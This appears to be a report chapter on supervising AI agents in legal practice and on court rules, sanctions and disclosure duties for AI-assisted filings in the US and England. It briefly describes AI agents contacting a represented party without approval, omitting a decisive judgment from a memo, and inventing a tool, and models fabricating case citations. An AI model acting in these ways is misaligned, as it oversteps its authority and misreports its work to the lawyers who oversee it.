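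The opinion was written for tools that answer a lawyer's requests. In November 2026, Meyers and Adler still said that the Model Rules don't directly address the autonomy of software that acts across a whole workflow.

The email to the seller's president illustrates the gap. Rule 4.2 applies when a lawyer *knows* that the other person has a lawyer. In a real firm, the agent might learn this on a call and send the email before anyone at the firm had read its notes. The supervising lawyer could then argue that no lawyer knew, much the same problem as in *Quoine*. Rule 5.3 fits this case better because it requires the lawyer to make reasonable efforts to prevent such conduct. Letting an agent contact people on the other side without checking who represents them would be hard to defend.

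### Supervising decisions instead of answers

Meyers and Adler argue that a lawyer using an agent supervises "a system of delegated decisions" rather than a single answer. The profession wrote its supervision rules for people and limited tools. An agent is neither, because it makes choices throughout the work but has no licence to lose and no judgment to train.

Suppose an agent reviews 400 contracts for change-of-control clauses. It decides which search terms to use and which files to read in full, sets 380 contracts aside as routine, and writes a memo about the other 20. A lawyer can check every statement in the memo and find no mistakes, even if one of the 380 would let the company's largest customer leave after the sale. The memo doesn't mention the agent's important decision, which was to set that contract aside.

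The lawyer could read a random sample of the 380 contracts. If she read 60 and found no missed clause, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the agent's error rate at about 5%, which could still mean 19 missed clauses across the 380. Opinion 512's example allows this kind of sampling, but a sample of 60 would probably miss the one contract that matters. The lawyer should also read the contracts with the largest customers and lenders, whatever the agent decided about them, and run an ordinary text search for the clause's usual wording.

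A supervisor also needs a record of what the agent did. The Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales has suggested data logs that let the responsible person reconstruct an agent's work, according to Bajina, an executive at the legal technology vendor Kord. A list of the files the agent opened, the searches it ran and the contracts it set aside would help a lawyer more than a full transcript, which would take too long to read.

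SCL objects that lawyers can't supervise agents rigorously and still give them much real autonomy. That is true if a lawyer approves every step, but less true of Shapiro's method. He lets Claude choose how to read and compare documents and concentrates his supervision on what goes out, so Claude has a good deal of autonomy over the research but none over the negotiation.

### Why drafts allow more autonomy

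A firm can correct a draft before anyone outside sees it. Once a message reaches the other side, the firm can apologise or try to withdraw it, but the recipient will still know, for example, that the client would accept a lower price. The message may also admit a fact or accept a term, and the other side might reasonably treat the message as coming from the lawyer.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes a serious mistake in 4% of its texts, and that a 15-minute check costs $75 and catches 80% of these mistakes. The check is worth its cost only if a mistake costs more than about $2,300. A mistake in an early internal memo might cost $400 in wasted time, so checking the memo isn't worthwhile. If a mistake in an email could give away a point worth $100,000, the same check would prevent $3,200 of expected loss.

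The $400 figure is based on someone catching the mistake before it leaves the firm. If the memo omits a contract and the lawyer checks the final email only against the memo, the lawyer will miss the error. Firms can therefore give an agent more freedom with drafts, but in the final check the lawyer has to compare the most important points with the source documents.

Access limits make the boundary firmer. An agent that can save an email as a draft but not send it can't contact a represented person or concede a point, however its task develops. This slows the work only a little, because a lawyer already has to read important messages. The agent could send routine messages without approval, such as asking the other side's lawyer for a missing signature page, if the software restricts the recipients and wording.

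The same boundary applies to messages to the firm's own client. A client who signs a bad agreement on an agent's advice, as the client in Litil Labs' test was about to do, may not be able to undo it. Court filings need even more care because the lawyer also owes duties to the court.

Under Rule 1.2, the decision to settle belongs to the client, so it isn't the lawyer's to delegate to an agent. The client may authorise the lawyer in advance to accept any offer above, say, $80,000, and an agent could compare offers with that figure. But $85,000 in instalments from a company close to bankruptcy may be worth less than $75,000 today. The agent can point this out and draft a reply, while the lawyer explains the choice to the client, who decides.

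## Court filings: why a human must sign

Court rules require a person to take responsibility for a document filed with the court, whereas reading an agent's email before sending it to the other side is mostly good practice. American federal courts require a signature, and English courts rely on named lawyers who have a duty not to mislead them. Even so, lawyers have put their names to many documents containing invented cases since 2023, which raises the question of what the requirement achieves.

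### Which steps software can take

Preparing a filing involves research, drafting, checking, signing and submitting. The US federal rules leave a good deal of this to software.

| Step | What software may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Find cases and suggest arguments | Read the authorities the filing relies on |
| Drafting | Write the whole document | Decide what the client is arguing |
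| Checking | Look up citations and compare quotations | Make a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts |
| Signing | Fill in the signature block | Authorise the signature |
| Submitting | Upload the document | Authorise the filing |

No general federal rule stops software from writing a brief. Even Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* imposed one of the harshest penalties so far for AI errors, wrote that her court does not oppose using AI for legal research and writing.

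Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed if the lawyer authorised it and the signature block gives the lawyer's name. An agent could probably press the upload button under that wording, as a legal secretary can, but the law in effect requires the lawyer to approve every filing first, however small.

English courts already accept much less human review in disclosure, where each side gives the other the relevant documents from its records, often using software to find them. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, explains that people have to test and validate the software but can leave the final selection to it. The council knew of no dispute over this use of AI that had needed a court ruling. Lawyers can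 test a search on a sample because they need an acceptable error rate across thousands of documents, whereas a single invented case in a brief with 60 citations can mislead the judge.

### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 requires at least one lawyer of record to sign their own name on every pleading, written motion and other paper, according to Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

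The person who presents the paper certifies four things:

- It has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side or causing delay.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
- Its denials of the other side's claims have a reasonable basis.

The signer certifies a belief that all this is correct, formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but doesn't guarantee it. What is reasonable can depend on the time available and on what the client could tell the lawyer, but there is a minimum. Failla relied on *Park v. Kim* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that lawyers must read the authorities they cite, and so confirm that they exist and are valid. An invented decision can't be existing law. A lawyer who runs a perfect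 citation checker but never reads the cases would still fall short of this minimum.

Clients who sign have the same duty. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court, applying an older version of the rule, upheld a penalty against a company whose president had signed an application without making a reasonable inquiry, even though the company had lawyers.

Judges can impose sanctions on the lawyer, the firm or the client. They can order a fine, payment of the other side's legal fees, or a non-monetary penalty, but no more than is needed to deter a repeat. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge acting without such a request must let the lawyer explain, and in New York's federal courts must also find bad faith. A careless lawyer who corrects a mistake quickly therefore has a good chance of avoiding the worst penalties, but ignoring a warning makes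 it much easier for a judge to find bad faith.

### The English equivalents

English lawyers have similar duties, though these come from several sources. Barristers and solicitors must not mislead the court or put forward arguments that are not properly arguable. The Civil Justice Council says that a lawyer who relies on an invented case in court breaches these duties.

A statement of case, the document in which a party sets out its claim or defence, must also carry a *statement of truth*. The party or its lawyer signs this to say that the party believes the facts in the document are true. Anyone who makes a false statement in the document without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. A skeleton argument, which outlines the legal argument for a hearing, carries no statement of truth, so its reliability depends on the lawyer whose name is on it.

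Courts can criticise that lawyer publicly, order them to pay the costs the mistake caused, strike out the case or refer them to a regulator. In the worst cases, courts can begin contempt proceedings or involve the police.

### From a $5,000 fine to a lost case

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

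In June 2025 the English High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators but decided not to begin contempt proceedings. The barrister denied using AI, but this didn't help her because the duty not to mislead the court applies wherever the false citations come from.

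*Flycatcher* shows how a lawyer can make a mistake worse by failing to correct it. Steven Feldman represented Affable, one of several businesses that a toy company had sued over trademarks. In June 2025 he filed a brief citing at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the quotations he attributed to them. Two days later, another defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of the errors. Feldman didn't withdraw the brief, and the other lawyer reported the errors to the court.

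Feldman's written explanation to the judge included a quotation attributed to *Mata*, the best-known decision on fake citations, but the words came from an article about *Mata*. In August he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case.

Feldman said he had given up an expensive research subscription and had no time to visit a law library, where he could have used one for free. He also said he put the first brief through three rounds of AI review and never fully checked the citations himself. Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases but rejected his claim that the automated checks had introduced errors into his citations. The case is therefore weak evidence about the quality of AI checkers but good evidence of what can happen when nobody looks up the cited cases.

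On February 5, 2026, Failla struck out the filings and entered a *default judgment* against Affable, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits. She had considered whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, whether his misconduct harmed the other side or formed a pattern, and whether he corrected it or was likely to repeat it. The client's likely remedy is to sue its lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

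Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported in October 2026 that a New York judge, apparently in the same case, later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the errors. The lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

The sums in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* were larger. Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers in Oregon for control of the family's winery and sought $12 million, according to the ABA Journal. Over five months, her lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the court sanctioned the client as well as the lawyers.

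In December 2025 the judge struck the briefs and permanently dismissed Couvrette's claims. Two lawyers must pay a $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 of the defendants' legal fees, according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, by the legal technology company Vaquill. The case was still ongoing in October 2026, so the outcome could change.

Oregon's appeals court fines lawyers $500 to $1,000 for each hallucinated citation, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. William Ghiorso, whose brief cited 15 such cases, could have faced a $16,500 fine in March 2026, but the court set it at $10,000 after noting his serious health problems.

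Ghiorso said he had delegated the work to his staff, who used ordinary search engines. The other side told him about the invented citations in April 2025, but he did nothing about them for seven months, Law & Crime reported. He was still responsible for his staff's mistakes, just as he would have been for an AI tool's.

Courts continue to impose smaller penalties. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (November 2026) reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors. Accepting responsibility seems to have helped him, and might have helped Feldman.

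### What the counts can show

Damien Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill. That is an increase of about five cases a day.

These figures count errors that were caught. Charlotin's list includes decisions where a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before a judge wrote about them. The list can also grow because opponents and judges check more carefully, or because more people report decisions to it.

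Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that people wrote with AI, which nobody knows. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 filings, or about 0.02% of 10 million. For the same reason, the high American total doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

Tests of AI tools better show how often errors arise before anyone checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they looked up legal sources before answering, which was supposed to prevent hallucinations. Newer models do much better. The leader in Artificial Analysis's version of the Harvey benchmark averaged 0.03 seriously misleading hallucinations per task. At that rate, a firm producing 1,000 documents a year would still have about 30 such hallucinations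 to find.

### Why England would ask witnesses, but not lawyers, about AI

In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council consulted on whether lawyers should have to tell the court when they use AI. It said they should not have to for statements of case and skeleton arguments, as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

One reason is that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it may soon be hard to say whether a lawyer has used it, or for what. A declaration could delay the case by leading to arguments about a search tool or a rewritten paragraph. The council also worried that naming the AI tool might suggest that responsibility for the content had shifted to the tool. The council wanted lawyers to remain responsible. Garfield, the AI law firm, already produces court documents on this basis, with a human lawyer overseeing them.

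The council treated witness statements for trial more strictly. A witness might tell a solicitor, "I think the van was going quite fast." An AI model asked to improve the statement could change this to "The van was travelling at excessive speed", which is clearer and more useful to the client but removes the witness's doubt. The lawyer can check a quotation against the published decision, but cannot check the new sentence against the witness's memory. Cross-examination might reveal the change, but by then the witness may have read the statement several times and come to believe it.

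The consultation paper proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. They could still use software to transcribe an interview. Respondents broadly agreed about pleadings but differed over whether witness statements needed new safeguards, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). Some of the problem is older than AI, since solicitors have long helped witnesses write their statements.

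The council published its final report in October. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) explains that the report kept the proposal on pleadings and skeleton arguments, but would have witnesses make the declaration about evidence. People giving evidence of fact should declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. The declaration concerns the result, so it would not ban any particular tool. A lawyer who signs a witness statement would have to make the declaration only when giving evidence of fact.

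Expert witnesses would have to declare when AI generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. Unlike a witness to an accident, an expert may have good reasons to include AI-generated material. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts in which 20% had used AI in their work as expert witnesses.

The Civil Justice Council's report makes 15 recommendations, most of which need further action before they bind anyone. The Council asks the Civil Procedure Rule Committee to write a new practice direction, which would supplement the court rules. It rejected a general duty to identify the AI tools used (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*) and a requirement that parties ask permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in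 UK civil proceedings*).

### Courts that ask for more

Other courts require lawyers to disclose AI use or confirm that they have checked its output. The consultation paper gives several examples.

| Court | Briefs and written arguments | Witness evidence |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (recommended) | A named lawyer takes responsibility; no AI declaration | Witnesses of fact declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
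| Northern District of Texas | A brief written with generative AI must disclose this on its first page | The rule covers briefs only |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | The filer identifies the tool, its use and the AI-written passages, and certifies that every citation is accurate | The same order covers any paper filed |
| New South Wales Supreme Court | If the author used AI, the document must confirm that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant | Affidavits and witness statements must state that AI did not generate their content |

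A Texas judge who sees the notice can check the citations more closely, or ask which parts of the brief AI wrote. But the lawyers most likely to disclose are probably those who also check their work. The notice will become less useful as AI use spreads, since a label on nearly every brief won't help a judge decide which ones to check.

The New South Wales rule for written submissions seems better designed because, like Judge Arteaga's order, it makes the author confirm specific facts about the citations. American lawyers already have to make a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11, so the extra certificate mainly reminds them what that involves. The certificate might have stopped a lawyer who had misunderstood how AI works, but it would hardly have stopped one who was prepared to mislead the judge about his research.

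### The case for a human signatory

A court can question a lawyer under oath, order the lawyer to pay, and refer the lawyer to a regulator that can end their career. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. Its vendor could promise to pay any fine, and perhaps post a bond, but an insured company may have less reason to be careful than a lawyer whose own licence is at risk. The vendor also won't know the facts of the client's case.

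The hearing in *Flycatcher* suggests that research logs would make a human signatory easier to hold to account but would not replace one. Feldman's answers about his research were so confused that a log of his searches would have been much more useful. But Failla also had to decide whether he had acted in bad faith, and for that she needed to hear from him.

Rule 11 also depends on the signer's belief, formed after inquiry. An agent can state in a brief that it has verified every case, but that statement may be false. After all, a GPT-5 shop agent invented the name and inputs of a tool it didn't have. Someone outside the system has to decide whether its checks were adequate for this filing. Even if future agents can verify citations almost perfectly, a lawyer will still have to decide whether enough evidence supports the client's story to put it before a judge.

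A more practical reason is that much of the work of checking a bad filing falls on opposing lawyers and judges. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), an Oregon appeal, the brief attributed invented quotations and propositions to real cases. The other side complained that its lawyers had spent billable time looking for quotations that did not exist, rereading cases and doing more research to confirm the law (Oregon Court of Appeals, 2026).

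New York judge Linda Kevins said that fake opinions could damage the reputations of the judges named as their authors, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Sanctions shift some of these costs back to the lawyer. In the earlier example of a court filing, we assumed a 5% chance of an invented citation and a $600 check that catches 90% of them. On those figures, checking saves the lawyer money only if an error costs the lawyer more than about $13,300. Leaving aside the embarrassment, the $5,000 fine in *Mata* would be too small to justify the check. The $110,204 in *Couvrette* would justify it even if courts caught only one error in eight. Fee awards therefore probably do more than small fines to make checking worthwhile, and a court needs an identifiable person or firm to pay them.

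Bad filings can also be hard to undo. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the appellant asked to replace the brief, but the court refused because the new version appeared to be substantially rewritten and the opponent would have had to start again. Feldman asked to replace his first brief and was also refused. If nobody spots an invented case, a judge may rely on it in a decision that other courts then follow.

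This argument is weaker for errors that lawyers find quickly. Rule 11's 21-day period gives them time to withdraw a bad filing, and if they correct it promptly, the other side may lose only a few hours. The clients in *Flycatcher* and *Couvrette* lost their cases because their lawyers kept filing false material. When a court dismisses a case as punishment, it is also responsible for part of the irreversible harm, most of which falls on a client who may never have seen the brief.

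### Signatures have not stopped false citations

The lawyers in these cases all had professional duties, and many of them signed the documents, so requiring a human signature plainly doesn't prevent every error. In Delaware, the local lawyer received the brief with almost no time to read it. A signature under those conditions is like a developer's click on "allow", and gives a court little reason to think anyone has checked the document.

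*Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* shows the same weakness. A lawyer signed and submitted a brief with false citations and a false statement of law, and the Oregon appeals court, rather than the lawyer, had to deal with the problem. Lagesen (2025) calls this "an unfortunate task" for the court.

But the counts leave out the invented cases that lawyers removed before signing, so they don't prove that signatures are useless. The comparison with coding agents is also limited, because developers often see only a command they can't interpret, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation. Another defendant's lawyer produced a detailed list of Feldman's errors within two days of the filing. So it is fairer to blame a lawyer who signs unchecked work than a developer who approves an unclear command. Blaming the lawyer is less fair if the firm allows only ten minutes to check 60 cases, and a court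 should then also look at the people who arranged the work.

A signature makes someone responsible for a court filing, but a person still has to check what it says. Oregon's appellate courts now specify part of that check. According to a notice from the Oregon Courts, anyone who uses generative AI for a filing must verify that the cited cases exist, that they contain the quotations attributed to them, and that any paraphrases are accurate. If the authorities are invented, the court can strike the filing, impose a fine, award fees or dismiss the appeal.

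### Software may be the better checker

Software is likely to do some of this work better than a tired lawyer, because boredom doesn't affect it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and lawyers checking their fiftieth citation may also show automation bias. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker from his work on the database and offers demonstrations of it.

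Feldman's reply brief cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC*, at "908 F.3d 49", meaning page 49 of volume 908 of a series of federal decisions. That page belongs to a criminal appeal, *United States v. Camara*. A program with access to the decisions could spot the mismatch in less than a second.

A program that checks only whether cited cases exist would not have caught every error. To defend the citation, Feldman produced a search result for a real case with nearly the same name. Failla found that this case concerned credit reporting and never mentioned the New York consumer law under discussion. If Feldman had cited it correctly, the program would have accepted it. The errors in the *Williams* brief are even harder to detect, because the brief attributed false quotations and propositions to real cases. A program could compare the quotations with the decisions,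 but deciding whether a case supports an argument often takes legal judgement. An AI model can try, and a person then has to decide whether to trust its answer.

It makes sense for software to check every citation and quotation while the lawyer reads the cases and concentrates on what they mean. This would change how lawyers spend their time more than it would change who signs. The duty in *Park* to read every authority may come to seem excessive for a routine case cited on an undisputed point, but software would need a good record in real filings before courts relaxed the duty.

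Courts could also run the lookup. A filing system could automatically reject a filing if a citation leads to the wrong case. It would need a complete collection of decisions, or it would reject filings that cite real cases found only in private databases. Feldman complained about the cost of those databases. Failla accepted that access was a real problem but pointed out that the case Feldman had meant to cite was in the public reports and in the other side's brief.

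### People without lawyers

The signing rule is hardest to defend for people who represent themselves. Under Rule 11 they certify their legal arguments as a lawyer does, although many can't judge whether those arguments are sound. Judge Arteaga's disclosure order and Oregon's notice apply to them too. According to English guidance for judges, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, a chatbot may be the only source of advice for some self-represented litigants, and they rarely have the skills to verify that advice.

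Of the five earliest cases in Charlotin's database, from April to June 2023, three involved people without lawyers. An American court dismissed one person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's fees. An Australian court rejected an appeal that cited fictitious authorities but imposed no penalty. The third case, in Manchester, may not have led to a formal decision. Five cases are too few to show a pattern, but the American and Australian outcomes differed greatly.

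AI drafting also adds to courts' work. Legal Futures reported that Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the council's working group, has suggested a strict page limit on claims to help judges who are struggling with AI-drafted documents from people without lawyers. A chatbot can write 50 pages as easily as five, and the other side may have to pay a lawyer to answer them all.

None of this shows that people would do better without AI. Someone facing eviction might use it to find a valid defence and organise the facts. Even a draft with one false citation could leave that person better off than having no defence. Databases of hallucinations record the failures but not these benefits. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that a review of AI in the justice system found people are measuring AI's efficiency but not whether it helps anyone deal with a legal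 problem.

The Civil Justice Council said in its consultation paper that it did not want to discourage unrepresented people from using AI, which could improve access to justice. Requiring them to declare AI use might warn the judge that a document could be wrong, but they might ignore the requirement, and no professional regulator supervises them. Judges also know that they can't rely on an unrepresented person's legal submissions as they can on a lawyer's. The subject was outside the working group's remit, but in its final report the group asked the council and the rule committee to consider guidance urgently.

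Letting the AI sign would not help these litigants. They would still lose if the AI's arguments were wrong, and the other side would have nobody but them to hold responsible. A fairer rule would ask them to certify what they can know, such as when they paid the rent or what the landlord told them. On legal questions, courts could provide the citation lookup for free and let people state their case without citing authorities. Courts could then penalize only people who keep relying on a case after the court has told them it doesn't exist.

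## Mazur: what a solicitor may delegate in litigation

Litigation involves starting a claim, delivering the papers to the other side and keeping the case moving. In England and Wales, doing this work for someone else without authorisation can be a crime. In September 2025 and March 2026, two courts gave opposite answers on whether a solicitor can delegate this work to staff who aren't authorised to do it themselves. Both rulings were about human staff, but they are the best available guide to whether a solicitor can delegate it to an AI agent.

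### Work the law reserves

The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six *reserved legal activities*: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Giving legal advice is not one of them. To carry on a reserved activity, a person must either be exempt or be an *authorised person*, which means an approved regulator has licensed them for that activity.

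The Act defines the *conduct of litigation* as issuing court proceedings, commencing, prosecuting and defending them, and performing related formal functions. Anyone who conducts litigation without being entitled to do so commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, and is also in contempt of court. They have a defence if they didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that they were committing the offence.

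### A dispute over legal fees

The Court of Appeal case *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026) began when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys said that two clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, owed it more than £50,000. It hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover the money. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation, drafted the claim and submitted it through the court's online system.

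Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves throughout, found that Middleton had no practising certificate. He was a former solicitor who had been suspended since 2008. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, had allowed Goldsmith Bowers to employ him under supervision. His supervisor, the solicitor Robert Ashall, said that he and Middleton regularly discussed individual cases and met in person every month.

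In December 2024 the SRA wrote that an authorised firm's employees could undertake reserved activities, and a judge relied on this letter. When the case reached the High Court, Mr Justice Sheldon asked the SRA and the Law Society for their views. The SRA abandoned its earlier position, and both bodies told him that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. On September 16, 2025, Sheldon agreed. He did not decide whether Middleton had been conducting litigation or supporting a solicitor in conducting it.

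The ruling threatened the way many firms worked. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) has about 17,500 chartered legal executives, most of whom are not authorised to conduct litigation. Law centres, which are charities giving free legal help, can have five caseworkers for each solicitor. CILEX hadn't taken part in the case and learned of the judgment only when it came out, according to *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* (Miller and Nelson, 2026). Miller and Nelson represented CILEX without charge in the appeal that followed.

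### What it means to "carry on" litigation

On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed Sheldon's decision. Sir Colin Birss, who also chaired the working group on AI in court documents, wrote the main judgment, and the other two judges agreed with him.

Birss interpreted "conduct of litigation" in the statute as the tasks themselves, such as issuing a claim, and "carry on" as directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. If a clerk issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf and the solicitor keeps responsibility for it, the solicitor is carrying on the conduct of litigation, so the clerk commits no offence.

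The Legal Services Board, which oversees the profession's regulators, had argued that "carry on" means "do". Birss relied partly on an 1888 case in which a solicitor's clerk worked in the City of London but wasn't carrying on business there, because the business was the solicitor's.

Birss also relied on the long history of delegation. In 1883 the House of Lords found that law stationers could take wills to the probate registry for solicitors, although statutes reserved the work to qualified people. In 1940 it made a solicitor pay costs over a case he had left to his managing clerk while he was away for weeks at a time, because delegating the work had not relieved him of his duty to the court. Birss concluded that Parliament must have known about this practice in 2007, and he found nothing to suggest that Parliament had meant to end it. Courts also read this offence narrowly because people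 can go to prison for it.

The other side had a good argument from the text, because the Act expressly exempts people who do probate work or prepare property documents under supervision but has no such exemption for litigation. Birss accepted that this might suggest Parliament wanted none, but thought it unsafe to draw conclusions about one reserved activity from rules written for another. His reading leaves it unclear why a supervised probate clerk needs an exemption if a supervised litigation clerk doesn't.

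### From prior approval to sampling

The Law Society first argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before anyone issues it, even if the deadline is about to pass and nobody can reach the solicitor. Birss called this "universal prior approval". The SRA suggested an exception for work such as simple debt claims. Staff could issue these without approval if they followed detailed instructions much like a fixed workflow, such as flow charts showing what to do, what to consider and when to ask for help.

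The Law Society then adopted the exception, but CILEX said that it had conceded the case by doing so. CILEX argued that if a clerk can lawfully issue a claim that no solicitor has seen, it must be lawful because the solicitor remains responsible, not because the solicitor approved it.

The court held that the Act doesn't require the degree of prior approval that the SRA and the Law Society wanted. How closely a solicitor must supervise depends on the circumstances. Some work needs approval before each step, but for routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample may be enough.

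Staff can also make some decisions themselves. Birss discussed a 1946 article from a magazine for managing clerks, which explained that a clerk who couldn't reach the solicitor might have to make a cautious decision alone when a case needed quick action. He took the article to show that clerks could make decisions without prior approval in a proper case.

The solicitor's responsibility must still be real. CILEX accepted that a solicitor could remain responsible for staff during a week's holiday but not during a year's sabbatical. Lady Justice Andrews said the test is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual".

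Birss later corrected three paragraphs of the judgment. The original text, which Miller and Nelson quote, said staff could do this work "provided" the solicitor arranged proper supervision. The Court of Appeal's press summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), uses similar wording. A reader could conclude that a clerk would commit a criminal offence if the supervision was weak. The corrected judgment describes supervision arrangements as a matter of regulation, so the offence appears to depend on whether the solicitor kept responsibility for the work. Very weak supervision could still be evidence that the solicitor had not kept it.

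### Which steps count

The court declined to list every task that makes up the conduct of litigation. It named seven kinds of work that are unlikely to count, taken from a Law Society list that nobody had challenged. The table combines two of them in one row.

| Step | Is it conduct of litigation? |
|---|---|
| Work before the claim starts | Unlikely |
| Legal advice about the case | Unlikely |
| Letters to the other side | Unlikely |
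| Gathering evidence | Unlikely |
| Instructing experts and barristers | Unlikely |
| Signing a statement of truth, or another document that court rules let a legal representative sign | Unlikely |
| Issuing the claim | Yes |
| Serving a statement of case | Yes |
| Preparing a witness statement | High Court judges have disagreed |

The definition therefore covers uploading the claim form but excludes much of the work that decides who wins. An AI agent could assess the evidence and recommend a strategy without carrying out a reserved activity, though whoever signs the resulting documents still has duties to the court. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* advises firms to keep records showing that authorised people take professional responsibility for strategic decisions as well as the key formal steps.

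### What the regulator expects

In its revised guidance *Effective supervision*, published on June 12, the SRA (2026) tells firms to base supervision on risk, including the harm that bad work could do to clients, how much judgement the work takes, and how experienced the staff are. A solicitor can delegate individual tasks or set up a standard process, as long as staff must refer anything unusual to the supervisor. Either way, the solicitor must be able to show that they directed the progress of each case.

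For low-risk, standard work, checking a small sample may be enough. The sample should include work that staff did not ask the supervisor to look at, since staff may not know which of their cases have gone wrong.

The SRA illustrates this with fictional firms. In one, a solicitor oversees three legal executives and five paralegals who handle low-value road accident claims. The solicitor writes all the templates, meets the legal executives weekly, and tracks caseloads, settlements and complaints. Staff can draft letters to medical experts and summarise their reports, but the solicitor decides whether each report is good enough and whether it helps the claim.

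Other examples describe failures. In one, a firm does high-risk work in large volumes and checks only a small sample because reading every file would be unrealistic. The SRA says the firm must pay for more supervision. In another, six paralegals use a template to advise clients on a property developer's leases. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template, so the firm gives wrong advice for more than five years. The supervising partner never sampled the team's current work, and the firm pays a £15,000 fine. The agent that applied an out-of-date limit to a $45,000 invoice made the same kind of mistake as the paralegals.

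The SRA may take action where unauthorised people in practice take responsibility for litigation. Possible signs include making substantive decisions about a case, determining strategy, or dealing with the court as if the case were theirs. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the clerk of 1946, who sometimes had to decide alone. A firm that lets staff make such decisions would be wise to record what the solicitor authorised and when staff had to ask.

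The SRA's section on AI is two paragraphs long. The SRA says firms should consider how to supervise AI-generated work effectively, and should ensure "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for any legal service delivered with AI's help. The SRA doesn't specify whether an agent may issue a claim, or whether a person must review all of its work or only a sample.

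The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026), published two months later, mainly concerns invented citations and breaches of confidentiality. It adds that AI "has no separate legal personality", so solicitors remain accountable to the regulator for what it produces. This does not settle how much an agent may do alone.

### Does the ruling cover an AI agent?

In November 2025, before the appeal, the Law Society said it was unresolved whether AI could legitimately be used to make key litigation decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*. The AI law firm Garfield wasn't worried, because it believed its technology did not conduct litigation. The Court of Appeal's judgment doesn't discuss AI, so any answer must be inferred from what the court decided about people.

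The argument for allowing an agent to issue claims starts with the meaning of "carry on". If it means direction, control and responsibility, a solicitor who keeps all three is carrying on the litigation, whether a clerk or a program submits the form. Only "a person" can commit the offence, and software isn't one. It would also be odd if a solicitor could entrust a claim to an inexperienced clerk but not to a program that made fewer mistakes. And if the Act is unclear, courts have a reason to read the offence narrowly.

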